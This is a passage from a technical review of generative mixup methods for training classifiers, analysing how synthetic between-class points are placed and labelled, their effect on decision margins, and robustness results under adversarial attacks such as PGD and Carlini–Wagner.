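$$d_j-d_i=\ln\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big).$$

For $\lambda=0.5$ the right-hand side is zero, so the point is equidistant from the two manifolds, as in GAN-mixup. For $\lambda=0.9$ it is about $-2.2$, so the point must be 2.2 units closer to class $j$ than to class $i$.

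That may be impossible. If each class is a single point and the two are $D$ units apart, then by the triangle inequality $d_i$ and $d_j$ can't differ by more than $D$, so $\lambda$ can only range from $1/(1+e^{D})$ to $1/(1+e^{-D})$. The table gives this range for several values of $D$, and shows where the point with $\lambda=0.7$ lies on the line from class $i$ to class $j$.

| Distance between classes | Lowest $\lambda$ | Highest $\lambda$ | Position for $\lambda=0.7$ |
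|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.622 | none |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 92% of the way |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 58% of the way |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 51% of the way |

The rows could all describe the same data in different units. Multiplying every coordinate by ten leaves the classification problem unchanged, but it changes which ratios are possible and where the points go. A Gaussian model avoids this because its fitted covariance changes with the units.

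The choice of distance measure has a similar effect. Sohn and colleagues show that the method can find equidistant points using L1 distance (the sum of the changes to all coordinates), L2 distance or L-infinity distance. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 color values. If two photographs differ by 0.2 in every value, on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 614 units apart in L1 distance, 11 in L2 and 0.2 in L-infinity. The L-infinity distance between two photographs is never more than 1, so with that measure $\lambda$ always stays between about 0.27 and 0.73.

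These distances also make the labels worse. If GenLabel uses them and two classes are one unit apart, an input exactly on class $j$ gets only 73% of its label from class $j$. With ten classes, all one unit from one another, it gets only 23%. The effect of GenMix's tolerance $\varepsilon$ also depends on the units. A tolerance of 0.01 around $\lambda=0.5$ allows the distances to differ by 0.04, so if the classes are only 0.01 units apart, every input passes, including those on the classes themselves.

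A simple remedy would be to divide distances by a scale $\tau$, so that the condition becomes $d_j-d_i=\tau\ln(1/\lambda-1)$. One could set $\tau$ from the typical distance between held-out real examples and their own class manifold. GenMix+GAN has no such scale. Equidistant points ($\lambda=0.5$) don't need one, because changing the units multiplies both distances by the same factor. The preprint plots GenMix+GAN's points only for $\lambda=0.5$, so these plots don't test the distance formula where the units matter.

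### The search for a point

There is no formula for the points, so GenMix+GAN searches for each one:

1. Start from a random input $x$ and invert the generator for every class, which gives a projection and a distance for each.
2. Call the nearest class $i$ and the second nearest $j$.
3. Hold the projections $m_i$ and $m_j$ fixed, and move $x$ a short way by gradient descent to reduce $\big(d(x,m_j)-d(x,m_i)-\ln(1/\lambda-1)\big)^2$.
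4. Invert the generator again from the new position, and repeat until the class ratio is within $\varepsilon$ of $\lambda$.
5. Give $x$ a soft label proportional to $e^{-d_i}$ for class $i$ and $e^{-d_j}$ for class $j$.

The general GenMix loop goes through the pairs of classes in turn, whereas here the starting point determines the pair. This avoids searching between classes that are never neighbors, but some pairs may get many more points than others.

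Suppose class $i$ is a ring of radius 1, class $j$ is a ring of radius 2 around the same center, and the target is $\lambda=0.5$. The search starts at $(1.2,0)$, where the distances to the rings are 0.2 and 0.8 and class $j$'s share is 0.35. The projections are $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so the gradient points along the line between them. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves $x$ to $(1.44,0)$, where the share is 0.47. The second moves it to $(1.488,0)$, where the share is 0.494, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. With a target of $\lambda=0.9$, the search would never finish, because the rings are only one unit apart.

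The search can also get stuck if it starts at a bad point. Suppose the classes are single points at $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and the search starts at $(3,0)$. Both projections lie in the same direction from $x$, so any small move along the line changes the two distances equally. The gradient is therefore zero, and $x$ stays where it is, with a ratio of 73 to 27.

A search that starts at $(0,100)$, by contrast, succeeds immediately, because the distances there, 100 and about 100.005, are close enough for an even label with a tolerance of 0.01. But the point is far from both classes, and a Gaussian model with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction would assign it almost entirely to the class at $(0,0)$. In Sohn and colleagues' plots the new points lie between the classes, so the searches presumably started near the data. An implementation should probably start there too and set a maximum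 distance from both manifolds.

### When the projections can stay fixed

Inverting the generator is the slow part of the search, so step 3 holds the projections fixed. Sohn and colleagues justify this with the triangle inequality. If $x$ moves by $\delta$, the distance to the old projection differs from the true distance to the manifold by at most $2\|\delta\|$. They conclude that the approximation is safe when the step is much shorter than the distance to the projection.

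This guarantee is weak because it allows an error as large as the greatest possible improvement: a search step of length $\|\delta\|$ can change the difference $d_j-d_i$ by at most $2\|\delta\|$. The approximation works because, for L2 distance and a smooth manifold with a single nearest point, the distance to the manifold and the distance to that point have the same gradient. Holding the projection fixed therefore gives the right direction, and the error shrinks with the square of the step length.

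For example, if a point at $(2,0)$ moves sideways by 0.1, its distance to its old projection on a ring of radius 1 becomes 1.0050, while its true distance to the ring becomes 1.0025. The error is 0.0025, compared with a guaranteed limit of 0.2.

The approximation is inaccurate close to a manifold. If $x$ moves from $(1,0)$ on the ring to $(1,0.1)$, the old projection gives a distance of 0.1, but the true distance is only 0.005. The approximation is also inaccurate where a small move can abruptly change the nearest point. At $(0.01,0)$, just to the right of the ring's center, the projection is $(1,0)$. If $x$ then moves 0.1 to the left, to $(-0.09,0)$, the nearest point becomes $(-1,0)$, at distance 0.91, while the old projection gives 1.09.

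Inverting again after each step corrects these errors. The preprint doesn't make clear whether this happens before the final check of the ratio. It should, since otherwise the search can accept a point based on an outdated projection.

### Faults in the generator

Even a perfect search fails if the GAN has learned the wrong manifold. According to *How to train your conditional GAN* (Ramasinghe, Farazi and colleagues, 2020, later retitled *Rethinking conditional GAN training*), basic conditional GANs produce outputs that lack variety, and they distort the relation between latent codes and outputs.

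A generator that lacks variety may never produce some kinds of example, a fault known as missing modes. Suppose class $i$ is at 0 on a line and class $j$ has two clusters, at 2 and 6, but the generator has learned only the one at 6. The search then puts the equidistant point at 3 instead of 1, beyond the real examples of class $j$ at 2. The distance formula assigns 88% of the label at 2 to class $i$. The synthetic points would therefore push the boundary into class $j$, the opposite of what the method is meant to do. Classifying held-out examples by their nearest manifold would expose this kind of fault.

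Distortion makes inversion harder because gradient descent moves slowly where large changes in the code barely affect the output, and overshoots where tiny changes affect it a lot. Ramasinghe and colleagues address both weaknesses by encouraging a bi-Lipschitz mapping, which keeps the distance between two outputs within fixed multiples of the distance between their codes.

Disconnected classes cause another difficulty. The possible codes form one connected region and the generator is continuous, so its outputs for a class are connected too. If the class has two separate clusters, the outputs must include a bridge between them. The GAN may almost never produce points on this bridge, but their distance to the manifold is still zero. If the bridge crosses another class, real examples of that class can look as if they belong equally to both.

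Ordinary GAN training can also fail on very simple data. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) shows this on a toy data set and proposes a remedy that mixes data points to train the GAN.

### Cost and other generators

Mixup makes a point with one weighted average, whereas GenMix+GAN solves an optimization problem for every projection. With ten classes, 100 gradient steps per inversion and 20 rounds of search, a single point takes 20,000 forward and backward passes through the generator. Making 50,000 points, as many as CIFAR-10 has training images, would take a billion passes. After the first round, one could invert only for classes $i$ and $j$ and check the others at the end. That would take under 6,000 passes per point, which is still a lot.

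Sohn and colleagues suggest using GANs that learn the inverse during training, such as bidirectional GANs. These train an encoder alongside the generator to turn an example back into a code. One pass through the encoder could replace the 100 gradient steps. But the encoder learns from real examples, and GenMix would use it on inputs between the classes, where its codes may be poor. Starting from the encoder's code and refining it with a few gradient steps would be safer.

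They also suggest flow-based models, which use a generator that has an exact inverse and a code as long as the input. These models provide a real density:

$$p_c(x)=p(z)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $z$ is the code for $x$ under class $c$, and the determinant accounts for how much the generator stretches or squeezes space. GenMix could then use its original ratio condition, and the dependence on units would disappear. The distance formula would be useless here, because a flow can typically produce any input for any class, so all the distances would be zero. In the published version of *GenLabel*, Sohn and colleagues mention flows and diffusion models as a way to handle data that their simpler models fit badly, but leave this to future work.

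### Mixing in a network's feature space

Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between photographs. Shifting a picture of a horse slightly to one side can change thousands of pixel values, even though the horse is obviously the same. The feature-space variant of GenMix, introduced in the previous section, avoids this problem by working with a robust network's features. It doesn't need a GAN, but like GenMix+GAN, it has to search for an input through a neural network.

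Let $f(x)$ be the network's features for image $x$, and let $h_{\text{mid}}$ be an equiprobable point in feature space. The matching image is

$$x_{\text{mid}}=\arg\min_x\big\|h_{\text{mid}}-f(x)\big\|.$$

The method adds the new image to the training set with a soft label computed from the two densities at $h_{\text{mid}}$. If the search doesn't reach $h_{\text{mid}}$ exactly, the image's features differ slightly from those used to compute the label. Recomputing the label from $f(x_{\text{mid}})$ would correct this.

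An ordinary network wouldn't work because it can give nearly the same features to many different images, including ones that look like noise. A robust network's features should also change less under a small perturbation, which connects a margin in feature space to one in pixel space. If moving an image by one unit never moves its features by more than $L$ units, a boundary at distance $M$ in feature space is at least $M/L$ away in pixel space.

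For CIFAR-10, Sohn and colleagues show six images made this way, from pairs such as horse and ship or frog and car, but report no accuracy figures. They argue that each image lies between the class manifolds because it contains features of both classes. This is weak evidence, since an ordinary mixup average of a horse and a ship does too. The images also come from a network that is already robust, so they might pass on some of its robustness regardless of how the features were mixed. Testing the method would require comparing these images with ones made by averaging two examples' features and inverting the average through the same network.

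## Mixing class labels and latent codes inside a generator

GenMix+GAN searches for an input that lies between the classes according to a trained generator. A cheaper approach is to blend the generator's own inputs and use whatever it produces. A conditional generator takes a latent code and a class, and either can be blended. (Confusingly, Islam, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *GenMix*, use the same name for an unrelated method that edits training images with a diffusion model.)

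### Averaging latent codes

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *VarMixup*, used one to replace mixup's pixel average. Their method encodes two training images, averages the codes and decodes the result:

$$\tilde x = D\big(\lambda E(x_i)+(1-\lambda)E(x_j)\big).$$

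The label is the same as in mixup. Mangla and colleagues argue that the data are closer to linear in the code space than in pixel space, so averaging codes makes more sense than averaging pixels. But they trained the VAE without class labels, so nothing in its training links a position between two codes to a class probability.

The reported robust accuracy is higher than that of adversarial training, even though the classifier is not trained on any attacks. That result depends on a second step at test time, in which the defence blends the latent code of each incoming image equally with that of a random example from a class other than the predicted one, then decodes and classifies the blend. It averages the predictions over 30 such blends. The table shows the results on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, under ten-step PGD with an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

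| Training | Blending at test time | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.5% | 0.5% |
| Mixup | None | 96.5% | 4.3% |
| VarMixup | None | 96.7% | 2.6% |
| Standard | Pixels | 71.9% | 37.0% |
| VarMixup | Latent codes | 88.5% | 78.1% |
| Adversarial training | None | 91.9% | 54.6% |

Training on the blended images left the classifier with almost no robustness to attack, slightly less than mixup did. On CIFAR-10, with a VAE trained on a different set of photographs, VarMixup reached 10.2% accuracy under attack and 91.1% without attack, compared with 7.5% and 95.5% for mixup.

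The high figures were measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the test-time blending. Mangla and colleagues computed each perturbation against the classifier alone and then applied the blending, which disrupts the perturbation. Even a classifier with standard training rises from 0.5% to 37.0% with the blending. They also ran a version of PGD adapted to the blending, and VarMixup stayed ahead of ordinary mixup, but they didn't compare VarMixup with adversarial training under that attack.

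VarMixup did help with accidental damage to images, such as blur and noise. On a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 69.3% with standard training to 82.6%. Most of this gain came from training on images passed through the VAE, which gave 79.7% without any mixing.

### Blending the class condition

One can also keep a single random code and give the generator a mixture of classes, instead of averaging codes. Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues (2025) did this in *GeMix* with chest CT scans classed as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed for limited data, with ordinary single-class labels. They then gave the trained generator soft labels and trained a classifier on each resulting image with the same soft label.

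The soft labels come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. GeMix picks a main class at random and sets the distribution's parameters to 2 for that class and 1 for the other two. The main class's average share is only one half, and another class gets a larger share in about 39% of draws, although Carlesso and colleagues write that these settings keep a clear emphasis on the main class.

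They trained three networks on 24,000 real images, with or without 30,000 mixed ones, and measured macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that averages performance over the classes.

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.888 | 0.919 | 0.902 |
| Real and mixup | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.898 |
| Real and GeMix | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.902 |
| Mixup only | 0.598 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
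| GeMix only | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.466 |

GeMix beat mixup on all three networks when combined with real images, but it clearly beat real images alone only on ResNet-50. With 3,000 test images, a difference of 0.002 is well within chance. The comparison with mixup is also uneven, because GeMix's GAN learned from a separate sample of 30,000 real scans that mixup didn't have. Carlesso and colleagues didn't test GAN images made from unmixed labels, so it's unclear whether blending the labels helped. They also did not test the networks against any attack.

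Rahimi Noshanagh, Teney and Marcel (2025), in *AugGen*, blend conditions too, but label the results differently. They work on face recognition, where each person is a class, and train a diffusion model on the same photographs as the recognition network. For persons $i$ and $j$, with conditions $c_i$ and $c_j$, the model receives

$$c^*=\alpha c_i+\beta c_j.$$

The weights needn't add up to one. A grid search tries values from 0.1 to 1.1 and scores each pair of weights with a recognition network. The score is high when the generated faces differ from both source people but resemble one another. The best value for both weights was 0.7 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. AugGen then labels each blend as a new person, so the network has to learn to distinguish the blend from both sources.

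This avoids specifying how much of each person a face contains. Rahimi Noshanagh and colleagues suggest a half-and-half soft label as a natural alternative, but leave it to future work.

AugGen improved accuracy more convincingly than GeMix. Adding 600,000 generated photographs to a dataset of 160,000 real ones raised average accuracy on five standard face tests from 92.5% to 94.2%. Adding 110,000 real photographs instead had about the same effect. On a harder test that allowed one false match per million pairs of different people, the share of true matches accepted rose from 70.4% to 78.6%. These tests involved no adversarial perturbations.

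### Editing an image towards another class

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced Diff-Mix in *Enhance Image Classification via Inter-Class Image Mixup with Diffusion Model*. The method edits a real image of one class towards another. They first fine-tune Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, on the classes in the dataset. Diff-Mix then adds noise to a training image and removes the noise with a prompt for the target class. The strength $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise it adds. For bird images, moderate strengths often produce a bird of the target species against the original background.

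The target class gets a weight of $s^\gamma$ in the label and the original class gets the rest. For example, with $s=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the target gets 0.84. (The paper's main formula gives this weight to the original class, but the worked values elsewhere show that this is a misprint.) The exponent $\gamma$ is used because the image's content doesn't change in proportion to the strength $s$.

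Wang and colleagues tested how much the label matters on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. With five real images per species and a strength of 0.5, a target weight of 0.35 lowered accuracy by 4.5 points compared with using no generated images. Raising the weight to 0.93 at the same strength turned this into a gain of 6.2 points, so the difference came from the labels. The best exponent also changed with the strength and the number of real images, so it has to be tuned for each dataset.

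On five datasets of birds, aircraft, flowers, cars and dogs, Diff-Mix raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 91.4% to 92.0%, slightly more than mixup did. With a vision transformer, mixup was marginally better. Diff-Mix helped much more when some classes had very few examples. On a version of CUB where the most common species had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it raised accuracy from 33.7% to 50.4%.

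Wang and colleagues attribute these gains to varied backgrounds, which stop the classifier from relying on a bird's usual habitat. Where the images lie relative to the class boundary probably matters little. In a test with birds pasted onto new backgrounds, accuracy on water birds shown on land rose from 56.7% to 63.2%. This test measures robustness to a change of scene, and the main experiments don't test robustness to perturbations chosen by an attacker.

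### Pushing the generator towards the boundary

Instead of blending conditions and hoping that the image lands between classes, one can train the generator to produce images that a classifier finds ambiguous. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, did this before GAN-mixup appeared. They take a trained classifier, hold it fixed and train a conditional GAN with an extra term in the generator's loss:

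$$L_G+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,P_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's output for the generated image $x$, and $U$ gives every class the same probability. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are and is zero when the classifier is completely undecided. The ordinary loss $L_G$ keeps images close to real examples of the requested class, and $\beta$ sets the balance between this loss and the KL term. Finally, Sun and colleagues continue training the classifier on real and generated images together.

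Each generated image keeps the hard label of the class requested from the generator. On the boundary between two classes, hard labels can have the same effect as soft ones. If the generator puts equal numbers of images from both classes in the same place, the average cross-entropy there is the same as with a half-and-half label. If the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place, most of the images generated there should come from one class, and training on them moves the boundary.

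The extra term favors uncertainty among all the classes at once, whereas GenMix's equiprobable points balance two. It also relies on the probabilities of the classifier that needs fixing, instead of an independent estimate of the data distribution.

The reported robustness is unusually high. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.9% without attack and 80.2% under PGD, compared with 76.2% and 38.9% for a classifier with PGD adversarial training. The largest stated radius for CIFAR-10 was 0.03, just under 8/255. If the PGD attack used a similar radius, this small 2019 model would beat the best one in Bunzel's survey of the public leaderboard. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on that leaderboard all rely on adversarial training.

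Gradient masking is a more likely explanation. On handwritten digits, doubling the amount FGSM could change each pixel, from 0.2 to 0.4 of its range, lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.3%. Athalye and colleagues list attacks that fail even at a huge radius as a warning sign. Defensive distillation, an older defence that Sun and colleagues also tested, similarly kept about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under both FGSM and PGD, but fell to 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

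The Boundary Conditional GAN classifier kept 80.7% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but this doesn't rule out gradient masking. Sun and colleagues state no limit on how much this attack may change an image. Without a limit, an attacker can always succeed by turning the image into one from another class, so an attack that fails on four images in five isn't working properly. Sun and colleagues also ran no attack that works without gradients, so the results are weak evidence of robustness.

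*Steering Diffusion Models via Class-Contrastive Influence for Few-Shot Medical Classification* (2026) is a more recent version of the idea, meant to improve accuracy on small medical datasets. It uses reinforcement learning to make a diffusion model produce images that would affect the classifier very differently on the two classes. For a simple linear classifier, such images tend to lie close to the decision boundary.

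### Why a blended condition doesn't fix the class ratio

Conditioning a generator on class weights of 0.7 and 0.3 doesn't guarantee an image whose class probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The GAN in GeMix wasn't trained on mixed labels, so its training didn't determine what they should produce. It might produce an image between the classes, or switch abruptly from one class to the other at some weight. Carlesso and colleagues describe smooth transitions as a hypothesis and list the lack of training between classes as a limitation.

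Even a perfectly smooth generator has this problem. In the earlier example, with class means at 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a condition of 0.3 for class 0 and 0.7 for class 1 might produce points centred on 0.7 with the same spread as the classes. Class 1 has 99.3% of the combined density at 0.7, 50% one standard deviation below that, and 99.995% one standard deviation above. All the generated points would get a label of 0.7 for class 1, but class 1's true share of the density is within 0.05 of that label for fewer than 3% of them.

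Choosing a better weight hardly helps. The share is exactly 0.7 at 0.534, but even if the generator's outputs were centred there, only about 4% would fall within 0.05 of the target. The random code moves each output too far for any single condition to control the ratio. GenMix avoids this problem by checking the ratio of its estimated densities at every point. The check is only as good as the density model, but it applies to the point the classifier will train on.

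Work on diffusion models supports the same conclusion. *BLENDER* (2026) combines text descriptions of two classes while generating an image. It finds that the image's resemblance to the target class depends on when the descriptions are blended during denoising, so the same two descriptions can give different mixtures. *ScoreMix* (2025) combines a diffusion model's denoising directions for two people's faces, then measures where the resulting images fall in a recognition network's features. They lie near the boundary between the two people, which suggests that blending can produce ambiguous images, but an image can lie near the boundary without matching a chosen mixing ratio. *MedDiffuseMix* (2026) avoids the labelling problem by mixing only medical images from the same class.

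The case for blending is that it gives more realistic images and needs no search. GeMix makes an image in one pass through the generator, while GenMix+GAN needs thousands of passes for each point. Carlesso and colleagues show CT slices that look far more plausible than pixel averages. Diff-Mix and AugGen show that generated mixtures can improve accuracy without exact ratios. If a somewhat wrong soft label does little harm, many realistic images that take little compute may be more useful than a few carefully placed points.

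But realism isn't always an advantage. When two classes are well separated, no real images lie between them, so a generator trained to produce realistic images learns to avoid the region where GenMix puts its points. An image can then look convincing because it belongs entirely to one class, which makes its soft label wrong. In the GeMix experiments, classifiers trained only on mixed images did better with mixup's implausible averages than with GeMix's realistic scans. *InstructMixup* (2026) also warns that generative mixing takes a lot of computation and can produce unfaithful images, especially when the generator hasn't seen the kind of data it is meant to augment.

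The two approaches could be combined. GenLabel could replace the blended label with one computed from the class densities at the generated image. GenMix+GAN's search could also start from a blended image. It would then begin close to the data and might need fewer steps to reach the target ratio.

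## Mathematical evidence that the mixed points widen the margin

GenMix checks the class ratio at every point because of a geometric argument. With two classes, let $D$ be the distance between the closest two examples from different classes. Any boundary that separates the classes crosses the straight line between those two examples, so it comes within $D/2$ of at least one of them. No classifier can therefore have a margin above $D/2$. Now suppose the boundary consists of exactly the points equally far from both classes. If such a point is at distance $r$ from each class, the triangle inequality gives $2r \ge D$, so every point on the boundary is at least $D/2$ from the data and the margin is as wide as it can be.

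Labeling a mixed point as half one class and half the other encourages the classifier to put its boundary there, because the cross-entropy at that point is lowest when each class gets a probability of one half. But the labels constrain the classifier only at the points themselves. With examples at 0 and 1 and a half-and-half label at 0.5, a flexible network could fit all three points while its predicted probability crosses one half twice more between 0.01 and 0.02. Mixup and GenLabel leave less room for this because their points cover the whole line between two examples, whereas GenMix's points all lie near the middle when the classes are tightly clustered.

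Sohn and colleagues support the argument with three small examples. The examples concern mixup and its labels, not GenMix, but we can easily work out what effect GenMix's points would have in each.

### Manifold intrusion on a line

The first example has three training points on a line. The points at $-1$ and $1$ belong to class 1, and the point at $0$ belongs to class 2. The classifier has a single parameter, $\theta$, and gives class 1 the probability

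$$f_\theta(x)=\min\left(\frac{|x|}{2\theta},\,1\right).$$

The classifier's boundary is at $|x|=\theta$, so its margin is the smaller of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, which is at most 1/2. Training minimizes the squared error, and every mixing coefficient is equally likely.

If mixup combines only points of different classes, its labels rise in a straight line from 0 to 1. The classifier fits them perfectly at $\theta=1/2$ and has the widest possible margin. But ordinary mixup also averages the points at $-1$ and $1$ and labels every result as class 1, including those at or near the class 2 example at $0$. These points pull the boundary inwards.

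The appendix of the Sohn and colleagues preprint gives a loss of $\frac23(2\theta-1)^2$ for each of the two mixed-class pairs and $\frac23\theta$ for the same-class pair. The total is lowest at $\theta=7/16$, which is the margin that both versions of the paper report. However, the squared error has one term for each class, and the appendix counts both terms for the mixed-class pairs but only one for the same-class pair. With both terms, the third loss is

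$$2\int_0^{2\theta}\left(1-\frac{u}{2\theta}\right)^2du=\frac43\theta.$$

The total becomes $\frac43\big[(2\theta-1)^2+\theta\big]$, which is lowest at $\theta=3/8$. So the conclusion survives the correction, and intrusion does more damage than the paper reports.

A more flexible classifier does even worse. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives the output that minimizes mixup's loss when the classifier can take almost any shape. At each location, this output is the average label of the mixed points that land there. In this example, the average gives class 1 a probability of $(2|x|+1)/3$ between the training points, so the boundary is at $|x|=1/4$.

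The table compares these margins with those from density-based labels, assuming a density model that has learned three tight clusters.

| Training points | Classifier | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, different classes only | $f_\theta$ | 0.5 |
| Mixup, all pairs, as published | $f_\theta$ | 0.438 |
| Mixup, all pairs, corrected | $f_\theta$ | 0.375 |
| Mixup, all pairs | Unrestricted | 0.25 |
| GenLabel | $f_\theta$ | 0.433 |
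| GenMix, equiprobable points | $f_\theta$ | 0.5 |

GenLabel recovers only part of the lost margin. Its labels jump from class 2 to class 1 at $|x|=1/2$, and this classifier can become steeper only by moving its boundary inwards. GenMix adds points at $-1/2$ and $1/2$ that are equally likely under both classes, and the classifier can fit them exactly along with the real examples. Both results depend on the density model, because a single Gaussian fitted to the two class 1 points would be centered on the class 2 example.

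Chidambaram and colleagues trained a network with 512 hidden units on the same layout. With $\alpha=1$, where every mixing coefficient is equally likely, the network classified the middle point correctly, giving it a 16% probability of belonging to the outer class. With $\alpha=32$, where most mixed points are nearly even blends and more of them land on the middle point, that probability rose to 60%.

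They also proved that this can't happen if no training point lies on a line between another training point and one from a different class. The best classifier under mixup's loss then gets every original example right and is continuous there. Image data seem to nearly meet this condition. On MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the original training examples was within 1% of standard training even at $\alpha=1024$. Intrusion is therefore mainly a danger in data with few dimensions, where lines between examples often pass through other examples.

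### Straight-line labels in the plane

The second example removes intrusion and changes only the labels. Classes 1, 2 and 3 have one point each, at $(-5,5)$, $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-5)$. The classifier is softmax regression, which computes a linear score for each class, here without a constant term. The widest possible margin is 5, and the weights $w_1=(-1,1)$, $w_2=(1,1)$ and $w_3=(-1,-1)$ achieve it.

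Sohn and colleagues compare mixup's linear labels with logistic labels, which follow an S-shaped curve like GenLabel's in the earlier worked example. They report that linear labels give a much smaller margin than standard training, while logistic labels give the maximum margin. They explain that softmax probabilities are close to a straight line only when the scores of two classes are similar, so fitting linear labels forces the weights for classes 2 and 3 together.

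The explanation fails at the origin, halfway between classes 2 and 3. Every score there is zero whatever the weights, so the classifier must give each class a probability of one third. The linear and logistic labels both assign zero to class 1 and one half to each of the others. Sohn and colleagues leave class 1 out of the softmax formula on this line, which hides the mismatch. Even at $(1,1)$, the widest-margin weights give class 2 a probability of 0.87, while the logistic label is 0.98.

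Labels computed from the densities of all three classes don't have this problem. The three examples are all 7.07 from the origin, so equal round Gaussians centered on them also give each class probability one third at the origin. Because the three means $\mu_c$ have the same length, Gaussians with variance $s^2$ give class probabilities at $x$ equal to the softmax of $\mu_c^\top x/s^2$. The weights $\mu_c/s^2$ therefore fit every GenLabel label exactly, and with $s^2=5$ they are the widest-margin weights above. The paper's claim for GenLabel therefore holds in this example, although this argument supports it better than the paper's own.

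Linear labels seem to do less damage than the paper suggests. Minimizing mixup's loss exactly over all pairs, with every mixing coefficient equally likely, gives a margin of about 4.7. Standard training gives a margin very close to 5 once the weights are large, because the layout is symmetric. So mixup narrows the margin by only about 6%. The published plots may reflect a different distribution of mixing coefficients or a classifier that hadn't finished training.

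GenMix would also find the widest margin in this example, since its even labels at $(0,5)$ and $(-5,0)$ put the two important boundaries in the right place. But its filter accepts ties, so it could add the origin as a point between classes 2 and 3, with a label that gives class 1 no weight. This does no harm in a classifier without constant terms, because its output at the origin never changes. With constant terms, the label would push the boundary of class 1 towards the class 1 example.

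On real data, the shape of the labels has a less consistent effect. Sohn and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on 133 small tabular datasets, after removing the intruding points. Logistic labels gave higher accuracy on 47% of the datasets, lower accuracy on 36%, and the same accuracy on the rest. They did not measure margins in this test.

### How quickly training reaches the widest margin

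In the third example, the positive class has points at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the negative class has $n$ copies of one point at $(-1,0)$. The classifier's score is

$$r(x_1\cos\phi+x_2\sin\phi),$$

where $\phi$ is the direction of the weights and $r$ is their norm, or overall size. The margin is the smaller of $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$, so the best direction is $0.25\pi$, or 45 degrees. Sohn and colleagues fixed the norm at 25 and found the direction with the lowest loss for each method.

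| Training | Direction | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | $0.30\pi$ | 0.59 |
| Standard | $0.22\pi$ | 0.64 |
| GenLabel | $0.25\pi$ | 0.71 |

Standard training misses the best direction because the negative copies outvote the point at $(0,1)$. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives, for a large norm,

$$(n+1)\tan\phi\approx e^{r(\cos\phi-\sin\phi)}.$$

The direction therefore falls short of 45 degrees by about $\ln(n+1)/(\sqrt2\,r)$ radians. About 33 copies would produce the $0.22\pi$ in the table. This shortfall shrinks as the norm grows, and at a norm of 100 the margin would already be 0.69.

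Ordinary training does make the norm grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on logistic regression converges to the widest-margin direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes. But convergence is very slow. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the error shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving it can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites later work that uses better step sizes to make the error shrink in proportion to one over the number of steps. GenLabel's advantage over standard training in this example is therefore speed, and a better optimizer could provide much of the same benefit.

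GenLabel reaches 45 degrees quickly because a classifier pointing in that direction can match the method's labels exactly on both lines between the classes. If the labels follow the curve $1/(1+e^{-(\lambda-1/2)/\sigma^2})$, the match occurs at a norm of $1/(\sqrt2\sigma^2)$. GenMix needs only the point $(-0.5,0.5)$, halfway between $(0,1)$ and the negative class, because a classifier gives it a score of zero only when pointing at 45 degrees. With 33 copies of the negative point and a norm of 25, adding this point with a label split evenly between the classes brings the best direction to within a millionth of a radian of 45 degrees.

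The labels in this example don't come from a fitted density. The negative copies are identical, so their variance is zero and no Gaussian model can describe them. The formula for the curve also comes from two classes one unit apart, but Sohn and colleagues apply it unchanged to lines of length 1.41 and 2. The example shows that labels crossing one half at the midpoint lead to the widest margin, but not that a density model would produce such labels.

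Fixing the norm also makes mixup look worse than it is. Mixup's soft labels penalize overconfidence, so its loss is lowest at a modest norm. With 33 copies and every mixing coefficient equally likely, that norm is about 6.7. The best direction at that norm is $0.22\pi$, which gives a margin of about 0.64, the same as standard training gives at a norm of 25. Sohn and colleagues are right that mixup doesn't converge to the widest margin as the norm grows, but training with mixup wouldn't normally make the norm that large.

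These effects may also fade in high dimensions. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, for linear models on high-dimensional Gaussian data, mixup and standard training learn the same classifier with high probability. For nonlinear classifiers, their margin analysis is more favorable to mixup, whose boundary can adapt better to the full structure of the training data.

### When the widest margin is not the most accurate boundary

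All three examples use single points or equal spreads, so the equiprobable points lie exactly halfway between the classes. With unequal spreads they don't, as in the earlier example with means at 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, where the useful equiprobable point is at 0.28. The widest-margin boundary depends on which examples are in the training set. With ten typical examples of each class, the closest two from opposite classes are at about 0.15 and 0.54. The widest-margin boundary is then at 0.35 and has a margin of 0.19, while a boundary at 0.28 has a margin of 0.13.

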